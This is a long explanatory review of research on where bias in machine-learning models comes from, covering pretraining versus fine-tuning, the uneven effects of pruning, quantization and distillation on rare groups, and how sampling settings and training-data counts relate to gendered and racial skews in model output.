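Other work on the biographies supports the same conclusion. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) tested small language models that had been trained to write less stereotyped text. The researchers kept the models' weights fixed and trained only a final layer to predict occupations. Every version, debiased or not, had an average gap of about 0.1 between men's and women's true positive rates. Because the weights were fixed, fine-tuning could not have restored the old bias to these models. Either the debiasing had missed the associations that matter for this task, or the labelled biographies alone were enough to produce the gap. Deleting gendered words such as "she" and "Mrs" from the biographies reduced the gap to 0.066.

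But the biographies may be an unusually favourable case for this view. *MABEL* (2022) tested a method for debiasing models before fine-tuning and found that the debiased models performed much like plain BERT on the biographies. They differed far more on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the starting weights seemed to matter more. An earlier study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), reduced bias in one round of fine-tuning and found that the improvement often survived a second round, including on the biographies, but not on every dataset.

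A thought experiment also suggests that a model's associations may be only weakly linked to how it treats people. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) imagine a region where southerners use "northern" as an insult and northerners never use the word about themselves. Teaching a model that "northern" is neutral would make it worse at understanding southerners and no better at understanding northerners. In tests of 13 models, they found no consistent relationship between gender associations and how well each model predicted the words that men and women would choose. They did not fine-tune the models, so their result does not show which stage of training is responsible. Tests of association also often disagree, which makes any such relationship harder to detect.

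Steed and colleagues studied two classification tasks in English and only the pronouns "he" and "she", and they warned that tasks other than classification might behave differently. RoBERTa is also tiny by current standards, and it fills in blanks rather than writing text. The amount of fine-tuning data may matter as well. Several hundred thousand biographies give a model many examples of who works in which job, whereas the hiring tool vendor described earlier had 20,000 applications. With fewer examples, a classifier might rely more on what it learned in pretraining, but Steed and colleagues did not test this.

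Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) attributes the biases of models such as Llama 3 70B, after fine-tuning on books, mainly to the books rather than to the models' design. But fine-tuning reduced references to Islam and Christianity in Llama 3 and increased them in Google's Gemini, so the starting model evidently still made a difference.

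The most direct challenge comes from Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they trained each model to give "women" and "men" more equal probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. In Llama, the gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06.

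They then fine-tuned the models to predict people's income, employment or credit risk, and compared them with models that had skipped the first step. Fairness between men and women improved in 23 of 27 comparisons. Many of the gains were small, such as the fall in Llama's gap in error rates from 0.275 to 0.265 on the employment data. On the small credit dataset, Llama's gap rose from 0.130 to 0.240. Still, the overall improvement was statistically significant on two of the three fairness measures, and accuracy did not fall significantly.

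Arzaghi and colleagues' result may differ from Steed and colleagues' partly because of the task. Examples from the income data state the person's sex, so the model's associations with "male" and "female" can directly affect its prediction, whereas the biographies had their pronouns removed. Arzaghi and colleagues also used a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, which may have preserved more of the pretrained model.

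Researchers have also found bias from pretraining in some fine-tuned image models and text summarisers. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) call it dangerous to conclude from earlier studies that bias does not transfer. They studied models adapted by prompting, which have no fine-tuning data to outweigh what they learned before.

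## The case that training and compression add their own bias

The dispute over pretraining and fine-tuning is about which data a model's bias comes from. In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that data is only part of the explanation. Developers also decide how large a network to use, how long to train it and how far to compress it, and these decisions help determine which people the model's errors affect.

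Hooker also saw limits to what developers can achieve by fixing the data. They would need to know in advance which attributes, such as age or sex, will matter, and to have complete labels for them. Developers rarely have either, according to *Bias in the Machine?*, an article on AI ethics that summarises her argument. Even when they have both, a model can rely on stand-ins for those attributes, like the gendered words in the biographies. Hooker thought better design choices could reduce harm with less effort than comprehensive data collection.

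### Why rare groups get more errors

Training normally minimises the average loss, where the loss is the penalty for a poor prediction on one example. For a dataset with two groups, A and B, in which A's share is *p*:

average loss = *p* × (loss on group A) + (1 − *p*) × (loss on group B)

If group A makes up 95% of the data and group B the rest, cutting group A's loss by 0.01 lowers the average loss as much as cutting group B's by 0.19. When a network can't fit both groups well, training therefore favours group A. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, gave the example of speech recognition, where non-native speakers contribute less to the average and tend to have a higher loss. They also showed that the disparity can grow, because people who get poor results may stop using the product, which leaves even fewer of them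 in the next round of data.

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, illustrate the trade-off with a model that has a single weight, *x*. The majority's loss is lowest when *x* is 0, and the minority's when *x* is *c*:

loss = *x*²/2 + *δ*(*x* − *c*)²/2

Here *δ* is the minority's size relative to the majority's. The total is lowest at *x* = *δc*/(1 + *δ*). For a minority of 5%, *δ* is 5/95 and the minimum is at *x* = 0.05*c*, so the minority moves the model only 5% of the way towards the value that suits the minority.

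A real network has millions of weights and can often learn a separate pattern for each group, but it may learn the rarer pattern much later. Each training step changes the weights in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest, which early on is mostly the direction that helps the majority. Bachoc and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the weights that fit the whole dataset lie very close to weights that ignore the minority. The training signal is weak near the weights that ignore the minority, so training can take a long time to cover the short remaining distance.

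They tested this on census data by training a network to predict who had a high income. High-earning women made up 3% of the training examples. The network needed 416% more training to reach 90% accuracy for these women than to reach 90% accuracy overall. If it reached 90% overall after ten passes through the data, it would take about 52 passes to reach 90% for high-earning women.

In another test, Bachoc and colleagues kept 50 pictures of one kind of object and 5,000 of each of nine others. ResNet-18, a common image network with 11 million weights, recognised almost none of the rare objects for about the first 60 passes through the training data. The extra training needed ranged from 450% for the smallest network they tried to 145% for the largest. Stopping training early or using a small network saves money but can leave a rare group with more errors.

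These figures measure accuracy on the training examples. A network can reach high accuracy there by memorising a few rare cases, which may do little to improve its accuracy on new people. Longer training could therefore close the gap on the training data but leave much of it in the finished product.

In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) analysed a simple classifier mathematically and found that it could at first learn a smaller group faster than a larger one if the smaller group's examples varied more. Group size mattered most near the end of training. The favoured group can therefore change during training, so a developer who stops early may get a different bias from one who continues.

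Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy supports Hooker's point about design. They changed the training objective to minimise the worst average loss over a range of datasets close to the real one. This protects small groups without needing labels for them, and it improved satisfaction among minority users of a text autocomplete program.

### How compression works

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, so they no longer affect its output. The usual method removes the weights closest to zero, often in stages during training so that the remaining weights can adjust. A weight near zero usually contributes little to the output. But a weight that is useful only for a rare group has had few training examples to make it larger, so pruning may remove it early.

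Quantization rounds the weights to a smaller set of values. Suppose the weights range from −1 to 1 and the developer stores each in 8 bits, which allows at most 256 values. These values are about 0.008 apart, and weights of 0.119 and 0.121 both become 0.118. Rounding affects predictions for everyone, but it is most likely to change those that were already borderline. If the network is less certain about a rare group, more of that group's predictions will be borderline. Some methods also use a small sample of examples to set the range of values allowed in the network's internal calculations, and a rare group may be missing from that sample.

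In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the teacher gives a picture a 70% probability of showing a doctor and 25% of showing a nurse, the student learns to match both figures, which contain more information than the label "doctor" alone. But the student has fewer weights, and its training usually minimises the average mismatch between its outputs and the teacher's. A rare group again contributes little to that average. The student can also copy the teacher's mistakes.

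There was less evidence on distillation than on pruning. *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021) tested distillation as a way to reduce the bias that pruning causes, but other researchers had observed that distillation could itself produce unfair student models.

### What overall accuracy can hide

Compression often has little effect on a model's overall accuracy, which can make it look harmless. In an invented example, the hiring tool vendor tests its model on 10,000 applicants before and after compression:

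| Group | Applicants | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,500 | 475 (5%) | 494 (5.2%) |
| B | 500 | 75 (15%) | 125 (25%) |
| All | 10,000 | 550 (5.5%) | 619 (about 6.2%) |

The overall error rate rises by only 0.7 percentage points, which the vendor might accept for a much cheaper model. But group B, which makes up 5% of the applicants, accounts for 50 of the 69 additional errors.

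### Hooker's experiments

Hooker and her colleagues looked for this pattern in image networks in 2019 and 2020. They trained the networks from scratch on labelled pictures, so differences between the compressed and uncompressed versions could not have come from web-scale pretraining.

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compares networks pruned to different levels, with 30 trained at each level on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Removing 90% of the weights reduced overall accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%. In 637 categories, the change in accuracy differed significantly from the overall change. Relative to that overall change, some categories gained and others lost, but the losses were more concentrated than the gains.

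Quantization had a smaller effect. One 8-bit method significantly affected 119 categories, and a 16-bit method affected 58. Because the researchers tested each category at the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 50 such results. The 16-bit figure is weak evidence of any uneven effect, but the figure for 90% pruning is far too large for chance to explain.

The researchers also asked 85 people to examine pictures whose usual label changed after pruning. In about 20% of them, the official label was wrong or the picture didn't show enough to confirm it, compared with 9% of other pictures. Some of what pruning removes is therefore error in the data, and losing it may do no harm.

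Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, examined how compression affects different groups of people. They trained ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair using CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men only 0.85%. The researchers pruned between 30% and 99% of the weights and, separately, tried two kinds of 8-bit quantization. Overall accuracy fell from 94.7% to 94.1% with 90% pruning and to 93.4% with 95% pruning. Quantization reduced it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

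The table shows error rates before and after 95% pruning. A false positive is a person without blond hair whom the network labelled blond.

| Group | All errors | False positives | Blonds missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.15% → 8.92% | 4.12% → 4.39% | 19.09% → 26.78% |
| Men | 2.37% → 2.95% | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.65% → 67.92% |
| Young men | 2.28% → 2.47% | 0.81% → 0.86% | 60.45% → 66.02% |
| Older men | 2.50% → 3.73% | 1.12% → 2.25% | 66.87% → 71.53% |

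Hooker and colleagues emphasised that the false positive rate rose by about 50% for men but only 6% for women. They linked this to the scarcity of blond men and concluded that compression consistently amplified unequal treatment of underrepresented groups.

However, the results for men and women depend heavily on the measure. The total error rate rose by about a quarter for both. The share of blonds that the network missed rose more for women, which narrowed the gap between the sexes from 43.6 to 41.1 percentage points. The comparison by age is more convincing. Older men's total error rate rose by 49% and young men's by 8%, and older men's false positive rate doubled.

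The largest disparity also existed before any pruning. The full network missed 63% of blond men and 19% of blond women, a pattern that the average-loss mechanism would produce when the training data contains such unequal numbers of each group. In this experiment, compression mostly added to a problem that training on unbalanced data had already created.

### Why pruning affects groups unequally

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, tried to explain these results mathematically. They derived an upper limit on the increase in a group's loss:

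increase in loss ≤ *G* × *d* + ½ × *H* × *d*² + smaller terms

Here *d* is the distance between the network's weights before and after pruning, so heavier pruning raises the limit for every group. *G* and *H* depend on the group.

*G* is the size of the group's gradient, or how steeply the group's loss changes as the weights change. Training ends near a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero, but the gradients of individual groups can still be large if they cancel out in the average. If two groups make up 95% and 5% of the data, their gradients cancel only when the smaller group's is 19 times the size of the larger group's and points in the opposite direction. A small change to the weights will then usually raise one group's loss and lower the other's, with a much larger effect on the smaller group.

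*H* measures the curvature of the loss. It tends to be larger when many of the group's examples lie close to the decision boundary, where the network switches from one answer to another. A slight change to the weights may change the answer for someone with a score of 0.51, but probably not for someone with a score of 0.99.

The researchers tested the theory on UTKFace, a dataset of more than 20,000 photographs of faces, by training ResNet-18 to classify ethnicity. White people made up 42% of the examples and a category called "Others" made up 7%. From the start, the network was less accurate for "Others" and the gradient for that group was larger. As the researchers removed more weights, accuracy for "Others" dropped sharply, while accuracy for white people held steady and even rose at high levels of pruning.

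The formula gives an upper limit on how much a group can lose but doesn't predict the actual loss. Tran and colleagues proved the link between group size and gradient only for two groups. Heavier pruning doesn't always widen the accuracy gap between groups. In one of their tests, a small network classified ethnicity, and the gap between the best- and worst-served age groups shrank from 17.9 percentage points at 30% pruning to 13.4 at 90%.

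They also tried a remedy that pushes each group's loss towards the overall average during training. Applying it after 90% pruning cut the gap in the same test from 13.4 to 5 points. But overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%, so a developer would have to decide whether the smaller gap was worth the extra errors.

### Gender errors in faster translation

Translation software showed a similar pattern. In *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) studied ways to speed up translation from English into Spanish and German. Both languages usually mark a worker's gender in the job title, so in Spanish a female physician is "médica" and a male one is "médico".

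The researchers wrote test sentences that made the person's gender clear, such as "That physician is a funny lady!" The gender matched the stereotype for the job in some sentences and contradicted it in others. They measured general translation quality with BLEU, a standard score for how closely a translation matches a human one, and scored the job titles separately.

The table compares a standard model with a version that combined several speed-ups, including 8-bit quantization.

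| Measure | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|
| Translation time (seconds) | 3,663 → 680 | 3,653 → 733 |
| BLEU | 33.2 → 31.1 | 27.2 → 24.7 |
| Correct gender, stereotype matched | 80.9% → 73.1% | 67.7% → 61.0% |
| Correct gender, stereotype contradicted | 44.2% → 34.9% | 39.7% → 23.3% |

The German results fit Hooker's argument well. BLEU fell by 9%, but accuracy on sentences that contradicted a stereotype fell by 41%. For women in stereotypically male jobs, accuracy dropped from 31.6% to 14.8%. But in Spanish, accuracy fell by a similar number of percentage points on sentences that matched a stereotype and sentences that contradicted one, so the gap between them grew only from 36.7 to 38.2 points. Even the standard model got most of the counter-stereotypical sentences wrong in both languages.

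The researchers also tested each change separately and found very different effects. Quantization alone reduced German accuracy on counter-stereotypical sentences from 39.7% to 33.2%. A simplified version of attention, which the model uses to relate words to each other, reduced accuracy to 33.0% but left BLEU almost unchanged at 27.1. Keeping only the most likely translation at each step had little effect on gender, although picking the most likely word can amplify a skew in other settings, as a later section explains.

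Simplified attention changes the model's design rather than compressing a finished model, so the study is partly evidence about compression. It also supports Hooker's broader claim that technical choices affect bias.

### Whether unbalanced data is necessary

Someone who blames the data could reply that training and compression only worsen an imbalance that already exists. If CelebA had contained as many blond men as blond women, the network might have recognised both equally well, and pruning might have affected both equally.

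Several results support this reply. When Bachoc and colleagues gave the rare objects 80% as many pictures as the others, the delay in learning them disappeared. Tran and colleagues repeated one group's photographs up to 20 times in the training data, and with enough repetition that group's gradient became smaller than those of the other groups. According to their theory, this should make the group less vulnerable to pruning.

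Balanced data does not guarantee equal results. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, built a test with equal numbers of examples and no link between group and correct answer. In one group of pictures, ResNet-18 had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, which was easy for it. In the other, it had to tell medium-sized mammals from carnivores, which was harder.

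They compared the gap in accuracy when one network learned both groups with the gap when separate networks learned one each:

amplification = gap with joint training / gap with separate training

In an invented example, two networks, each trained on a different group, are 95% and 85% accurate, while a single network trained on both groups is 94% accurate on the first and 80% on the second. The gap grows from 10 to 14 points, an amplification of 1.4. Bell and Sagun found that joint training widened the gap. The network eventually classified every training picture correctly in both groups but remained less accurate on new pictures from the harder group. Amplification varied with the network's design, its size and how long it was trained.

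They also found larger gaps than expected from separate training in two tests with balanced data about people. One test was estimating age from the faces of people of different races, and the other was recognising objects from households with different incomes.

A model can therefore make more errors on one group than another even when the training data contain equal numbers of each, because one group can be harder to classify. The content of the data still matters. Different networks partly agreed on which pairs of pictures were hard, so some of the difficulty came from the pictures themselves. Bell and Sagun also cite an earlier study in which models did not amplify correlations between group and label when the training data contained none. This suggests that a stereotype, unlike a gap in accuracy, needs a source in the data.

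There is less evidence that compression alone harms groups in balanced data. *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024), a survey, cites a study of handwritten digits in which pruning reduced accuracy by different amounts depending on a digit's tilt and thickness. On a dataset with ten equally common kinds of object, Hooker and colleagues found significant effects on one kind at 30% and 50% pruning, and on two at 90%.

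Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) challenged their conclusions about compression most directly, in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*. They also pruned ResNet-18 on CelebA, but trained it for longer and chose which weights to remove by comparing them across the whole network instead of layer by layer. In most of their tests, a single network also learned all 40 attributes at once. With this procedure, they could remove 90–95% of the weights without a significant increase in bias, and overall accuracy rose slightly. Bias increased for some attributes when they removed more.

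This undermines the idea that heavy pruning always adds bias, but it supports Hooker's argument that design choices matter. Iofinova and colleagues measured how much a network exaggerates the link between a group and an attribute. If 70% of people with oval faces are women, for example, but women make up 85% of the people the network labels as having oval faces, the exaggeration is 0.15. For oval faces, the unpruned network's exaggeration was 0.15 when it was trained on that attribute alone and 0.04 when it was trained on all 40 attributes together. Both cases used the same photographs, so the imbalance in the data cannot explain the difference.

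Later work on pruning likewise found that methods with similar overall accuracy could treat groups differently. *Sparse Model Soups* (2023) compared standard pruning on CelebA with a method that averages the weights of several pruned networks, and found differences between groups once more than 90% of the weights were removed. In *Balancing Act* (2023), one group lost about ten percentage points more accuracy than the average after pruning and ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers reduced such disparities by limiting how far each group's loss of accuracy could exceed the overall loss. This method requires group labels, which Hooker had warned developers often lack.

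## How much of a model's bias can be read from its web data

Training pushes a model to match the proportions in its data, so simple counts, such as how often "nurse" appears with "she", should partly predict the model's bias. Outsiders can check this only when the developer has published the data, and few developers do. In the open models researchers have examined, the counts predict fairly well which occupations a model links with women and which with men, but they are less reliable for predicting how strongly its output favors one gender.

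### From proportions to output

Suppose "she" follows a mention of a nurse 80% of the time in the training text and "he" 20%. When nothing else in the passage indicates the nurse's gender, a well-fitted model gives "she" a probability of 0.8. The word that appears in the output also depends on how the software picks from these probabilities.

The simplest method is to draw a word at random in proportion to the probabilities, which makes 80% of the nurses women. Many programs first adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, *T*. They raise each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

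adjusted probability of "she" = 0.8<sup>1/*T*</sup> / (0.8<sup>1/*T*</sup> + 0.2<sup>1/*T*</sup>)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay at 0.8 for a woman and 0.2 for a man. At 0.7, raising each to the power of about 1.43 turns 0.8 into 0.727 and 0.2 into 0.100. Dividing 0.727 by their sum, 0.827, gives an adjusted probability of about 88% for a woman. As the temperature approaches zero, this probability approaches 100%, which is the same as always choosing the most likely word. The model then makes every nurse a woman, although one in five nurses in the training text was a man.

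Two other common settings discard unlikely words before a word is drawn. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely words, for example 40, which will usually include both pronouns. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The table shows the results when "she" and "he" are the only candidates.

| "She" in the text | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Top-p 0.9 | Likeliest word only |
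|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 60% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 80% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

A product can therefore exaggerate a stereotype even if the model learned the proportions in its data perfectly. More training or a better fit to the data wouldn't remove this kind of amplification, but changing the setting might.

### Counting people in LAION-400M

LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures from Common Crawl. Several models in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, were trained on it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find and label the people in the roughly 90% of pictures that were still online.

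The software drew about 277 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes too small to label reliably, which left about 200 million. Of these, 42% showed men, 35% showed women, and the rest were mixed or unclear. White people made up about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The software could not assign a race or ethnicity in more than half of the boxes.

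A classifier assigned these labels based on people's appearance, so they don't record how people identify. The gender labels include only men and women. Race was harder to judge, and two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than they agreed with the classifier.

The researchers then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "fraud" and "suspect". Men appeared in the matching pictures 57% more often than expected from their share of the dataset. People the software labelled Black appeared 51% more often than expected, and those it labelled Middle Eastern 206% more often, while white and East Asian people appeared 22% less often. The word list also includes "arrest" and "prosecution", so some of these pictures may show police officers, lawyers or victims. A model that learns from the captions may still associate the overrepresented groups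 with crime.

To find out whether such patterns reach the models, Girrbach and colleagues took 2,261 words for types of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the percentage of women in the pictures whose captions contained it, leaving out pictures that showed both men and women. They then measured how much closer OpenCLIP placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

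The correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the pictures used to test the model. Its square, *R*², is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. *R*² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 and was highest for test pictures taken from LAION-400M itself.

The researchers also used two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion to generate up to 100 usable pictures for each word. The percentage of women in these pictures followed the percentage in LAION-400M about as closely, with an *R*² of 0.63 to 0.64. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection, so the researchers had to assume the two datasets have similar contents.

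### What the correlation leaves open

Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results as showing that co-occurrence in the data linearly predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias. This figure doesn't separate bias caused by the data from bias caused by the training procedure, because some of the unexplained variation could come from measurement error or from indirect associations in the same data. If "sailor" often appears with "beard", for example, a model could link sailors with men even through captions whose pictures show no one.

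A correlation also can't establish that the counted pairs caused the model's bias. Steed and colleagues found that two models' biases can resemble each other because both come from the same culture. This is less of a concern for the OpenCLIP models, which learned their associations from LAION-400M, but the count may still be a proxy for something else in that dataset. Results for Stable Diffusion are harder to interpret because it processes prompts with part of OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is not public.

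Retraining a model on altered data is a stronger test. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) did this with small BERT-like models trained on only 100 million words. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the dataset about 59% larger. The resulting model had a clearly lower combined bias score on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicates lowered the score only slightly. Balancing the genders therefore reduced the bias, at least in a very small model.

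*R*² also doesn't measure amplification. In an invented example, women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of the training pictures for three occupations, and 5%, 50% and 95% of the generated pictures. A straight line fits these figures perfectly, so *R*² is 1, even though the model exaggerates both skews. A model that reduced women's share by ten points in every occupation would also have an *R*² of 1.

The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. The evidence for text is wider. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that, for most kinds of bias they tested, two language models preferred a stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often in their training data.

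### Amplification that comes from the comparison

Measuring amplification requires comparing the size of the skew in the data with the size of the skew in the output. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for Stable Diffusion and 62 occupations, using the formula:

amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

*G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* is the percentage in the training pictures. For engineers, *T* is 25% and *G* is 10%. These are 25 and 40 percentage points from an even split, so the amplification is 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points.

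The average across occupations was 12.57 points, but this is weaker evidence that the model adds bias than it appears, because the prompts differed from the training captions. The prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer", did not mention gender. More than half of the captions did, and more often when the person's gender was unusual for the job. Among pictures of mechanics, the caption specified gender for 68% of the women and 30% of the men. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in text, where "male nurse" is more common than "female nurse".

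Among training images whose captions didn't specify gender, women made up 10% of the engineers, the same share as in the generated pictures. The prompts didn't specify gender either, so the model apparently reproduced what it had learned from images with such captions.

Prompts and captions also differed in meaning. Some captions containing "president" referred to the heads of companies, charities and sports bodies, while the model usually drew a national leader. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions worded more like the prompts.

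| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| The original captions, also used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many captions state the person's gender, and the model depicted that gender 98% of the time. For captions that did not state gender, amplification was 2.05 points.

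About two thirds of the apparent amplification therefore disappeared once the researchers compared like with like. Amplification also varied with the wording of the prompt. Under the strictest comparison that kept the original prompts, it was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "a portrait photo of". The model generated mostly men for a portrait of an attorney and mostly women for an attorney at work.

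This changes the explanation of the bias more than its effect on users. Someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only 10% of the time. But a developer who blamed the training procedure would be wrong about the cause. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the requests people make.

### Occupations in Dolma and OLMo

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for text in *How Far Can Bias Go?*. They studied OLMo 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and its public training dataset, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted gendered words, such as "he" and "uncle", that appeared in the same sentence as the job title.

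Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women's share of most occupations was lower in Dolma than in the American workforce, so the training data was itself more skewed than the labour market.

The researchers then had three versions of OLMo write more than three million texts in total. The base model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and the two post-trained versions answered requests to describe a person in the job. The researchers kept a text only if all its gendered words pointed to the same gender.

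| Source | Women's share compared with Dolma | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | – | 25 points |
| Base model | −8.5 points | 35 points |
| After instruction tuning | +10.5 points | 21 points |
| After preference training as well | +27.1 points | 25 points |

The base model largely reproduced Dolma's pattern across occupations, with somewhat fewer women. Instruction tuning partly corrected the imbalance. The final version overcorrected. It presented women more often than men in most occupations and ended up as far from an even split as Dolma. Women's share rose by 52 points in the sciences but only about 10 in construction jobs, so some of the old pattern of "men's jobs" survived. The base and later versions were given different prompts, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from training.

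The 8.5-point drop in the base model also doesn't quite match the expected effect of a low sampling temperature, which is to exaggerate a skew in whichever direction it already runs. Personal care jobs leaned towards women in Dolma, so a low temperature should have raised women's share of them. Instead, that share fell by 5.6 points, bringing these jobs closer to an even split. Cleaning jobs did move towards women, by 2.7 points, but the overall pattern looks more like a general shift towards men.

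Part of this shift may come from the way the researchers counted. In Dolma they counted individual words, but in OLMo's output they counted whole texts and discarded those with both male and female words. If every text contained two gendered words, each with an independent 30% chance of being female, both words would be female in 9% of texts and male in 49%. After the mixed texts were discarded, women's share would be 9/58, or about 16%, although 30% of the words were female. The distortion in the real texts is probably smaller, because the gendered words in a text about one worker often refer to the same person. The mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found could also matter, since people may be more likely to mention an engineer's gender when she is a woman.

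### Why the sampling settings seemed to matter little

Thaler and colleagues tried four sampling settings: temperature 1, temperature 0.7, top-k with 40 words and top-p with a threshold of 0.9. The setting and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. The base model's output correlated strongly with Dolma under every setting. The small effect of the sampling setting seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised the share of female nurses from 80% to 88%.

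The two results are compatible because the 3% is a share of the variation, not the size of a shift. Women's share varies so much between occupations that even a noticeable shift explains little of the total variation. Suppose the share has a standard deviation of 20 points across occupations, and a temperature of 0.7 lowers it by 7 points compared with the other three settings. The choice of setting would then explain only about 2% of the variation. Shifts in opposite directions would reduce the figure further. A low temperature raises women's share among nurses and lowers it among plumbers, and these changes partly cancel in the average.

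A strong correlation with the training data isn't evidence against an effect either. If a low temperature moves one occupation from 80% to 88% and another from 20% to 12%, their order stays the same and the correlation hardly changes.

Two of the settings also shouldn't have made much difference, because keeping the 40 most likely words rarely removes a pronoun, and a top-p threshold of 0.9 removes one only when the skew is already strong. The researchers did not test always choosing the most likely word, which should have the largest effect based on the arithmetic. Their result is good evidence that OLMo's bias doesn't depend on one unusual setting, but it doesn't show that a developer can ignore these settings.

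### Where word counts fail

Some models depart from their training data in ways that simple counts don't predict. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined models that translate speech into languages with grammatical gender. The training data used masculine forms more often overall, but none of the models closely matched the balance of masculine and feminine forms for each term. Speech also carries information that word counts omit, such as the sound of the speaker's voice.

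*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) reports a larger mismatch in ClinicalBERT, a small model for medical records. It found that 65.6% of the model's statistically significant associations with demographic groups contradicted the text the model learned from, and it concludes that the model itself generated most of the bias. However, ClinicalBERT's developers started from a model already trained on other text, so some of the associations may have come from that text. The result is also weak evidence about the large models in general use, because it comes from one small, specialised model.

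The bias a model shows can also depend on the type of text it writes. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared language models with surveys about 22 jobs and household roles in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. The models' answers broadly matched the local survey when they were asked directly which gender people associate with a role, but men appeared more often when the models wrote entertainment media in local languages, approaching the share of about 75% that earlier studies had found in film and television.

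If the models learned this pattern from scripts and stories, a count over all web text would miss it, because that count would mix fiction with news and employment statistics. The models' output resembles film and television, which makes this explanation plausible, but the comparison did not trace the output to particular training documents.

Many studies can't examine the training data, so they compare a model's output with the real world. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that image generators drew men 93.0% of the time for male-dominated jobs and 22.5% of the time for female-dominated ones. For jobs without a strong stereotype, the figure was 68.3%. In male-dominated jobs, men's share of the pictures exceeded their share of the workforce.

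The paper calls this amplification, which fairly describes what users see but combines two steps. The web data may already show a smaller share of women in a job than the workforce has, as Dolma did, and the model may then reproduce that gap or widen it. Only comparing the model's output with its training data can show which happened.

### Toxic data and toxic output

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) was an early study of toxic language in web data and models. It counted a text as toxic if Perspective API, an automated tool, estimated the probability that it was toxic to be at least 0.5. By this standard, 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data were toxic, as were 2.1% of those in a public imitation of that dataset.

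They then took 100,000 sentences from the public dataset, cut each in half and had five models continue the first half, which served as the prompt. GPT-2 produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts for 48% of the harmless prompts. If each of those prompts carried the same risk, the chance of toxic text would be about 2.6% per attempt.

These harmless openings were not typical, however. The researchers chose half of the sentences from those with toxicity scores above 0.5, and in most of the toxic sentences only the first or second half was toxic. More than a third of the harmless openings therefore came from toxic sentences. A model that accurately predicted the rest of such a sentence would sometimes have to write something offensive.

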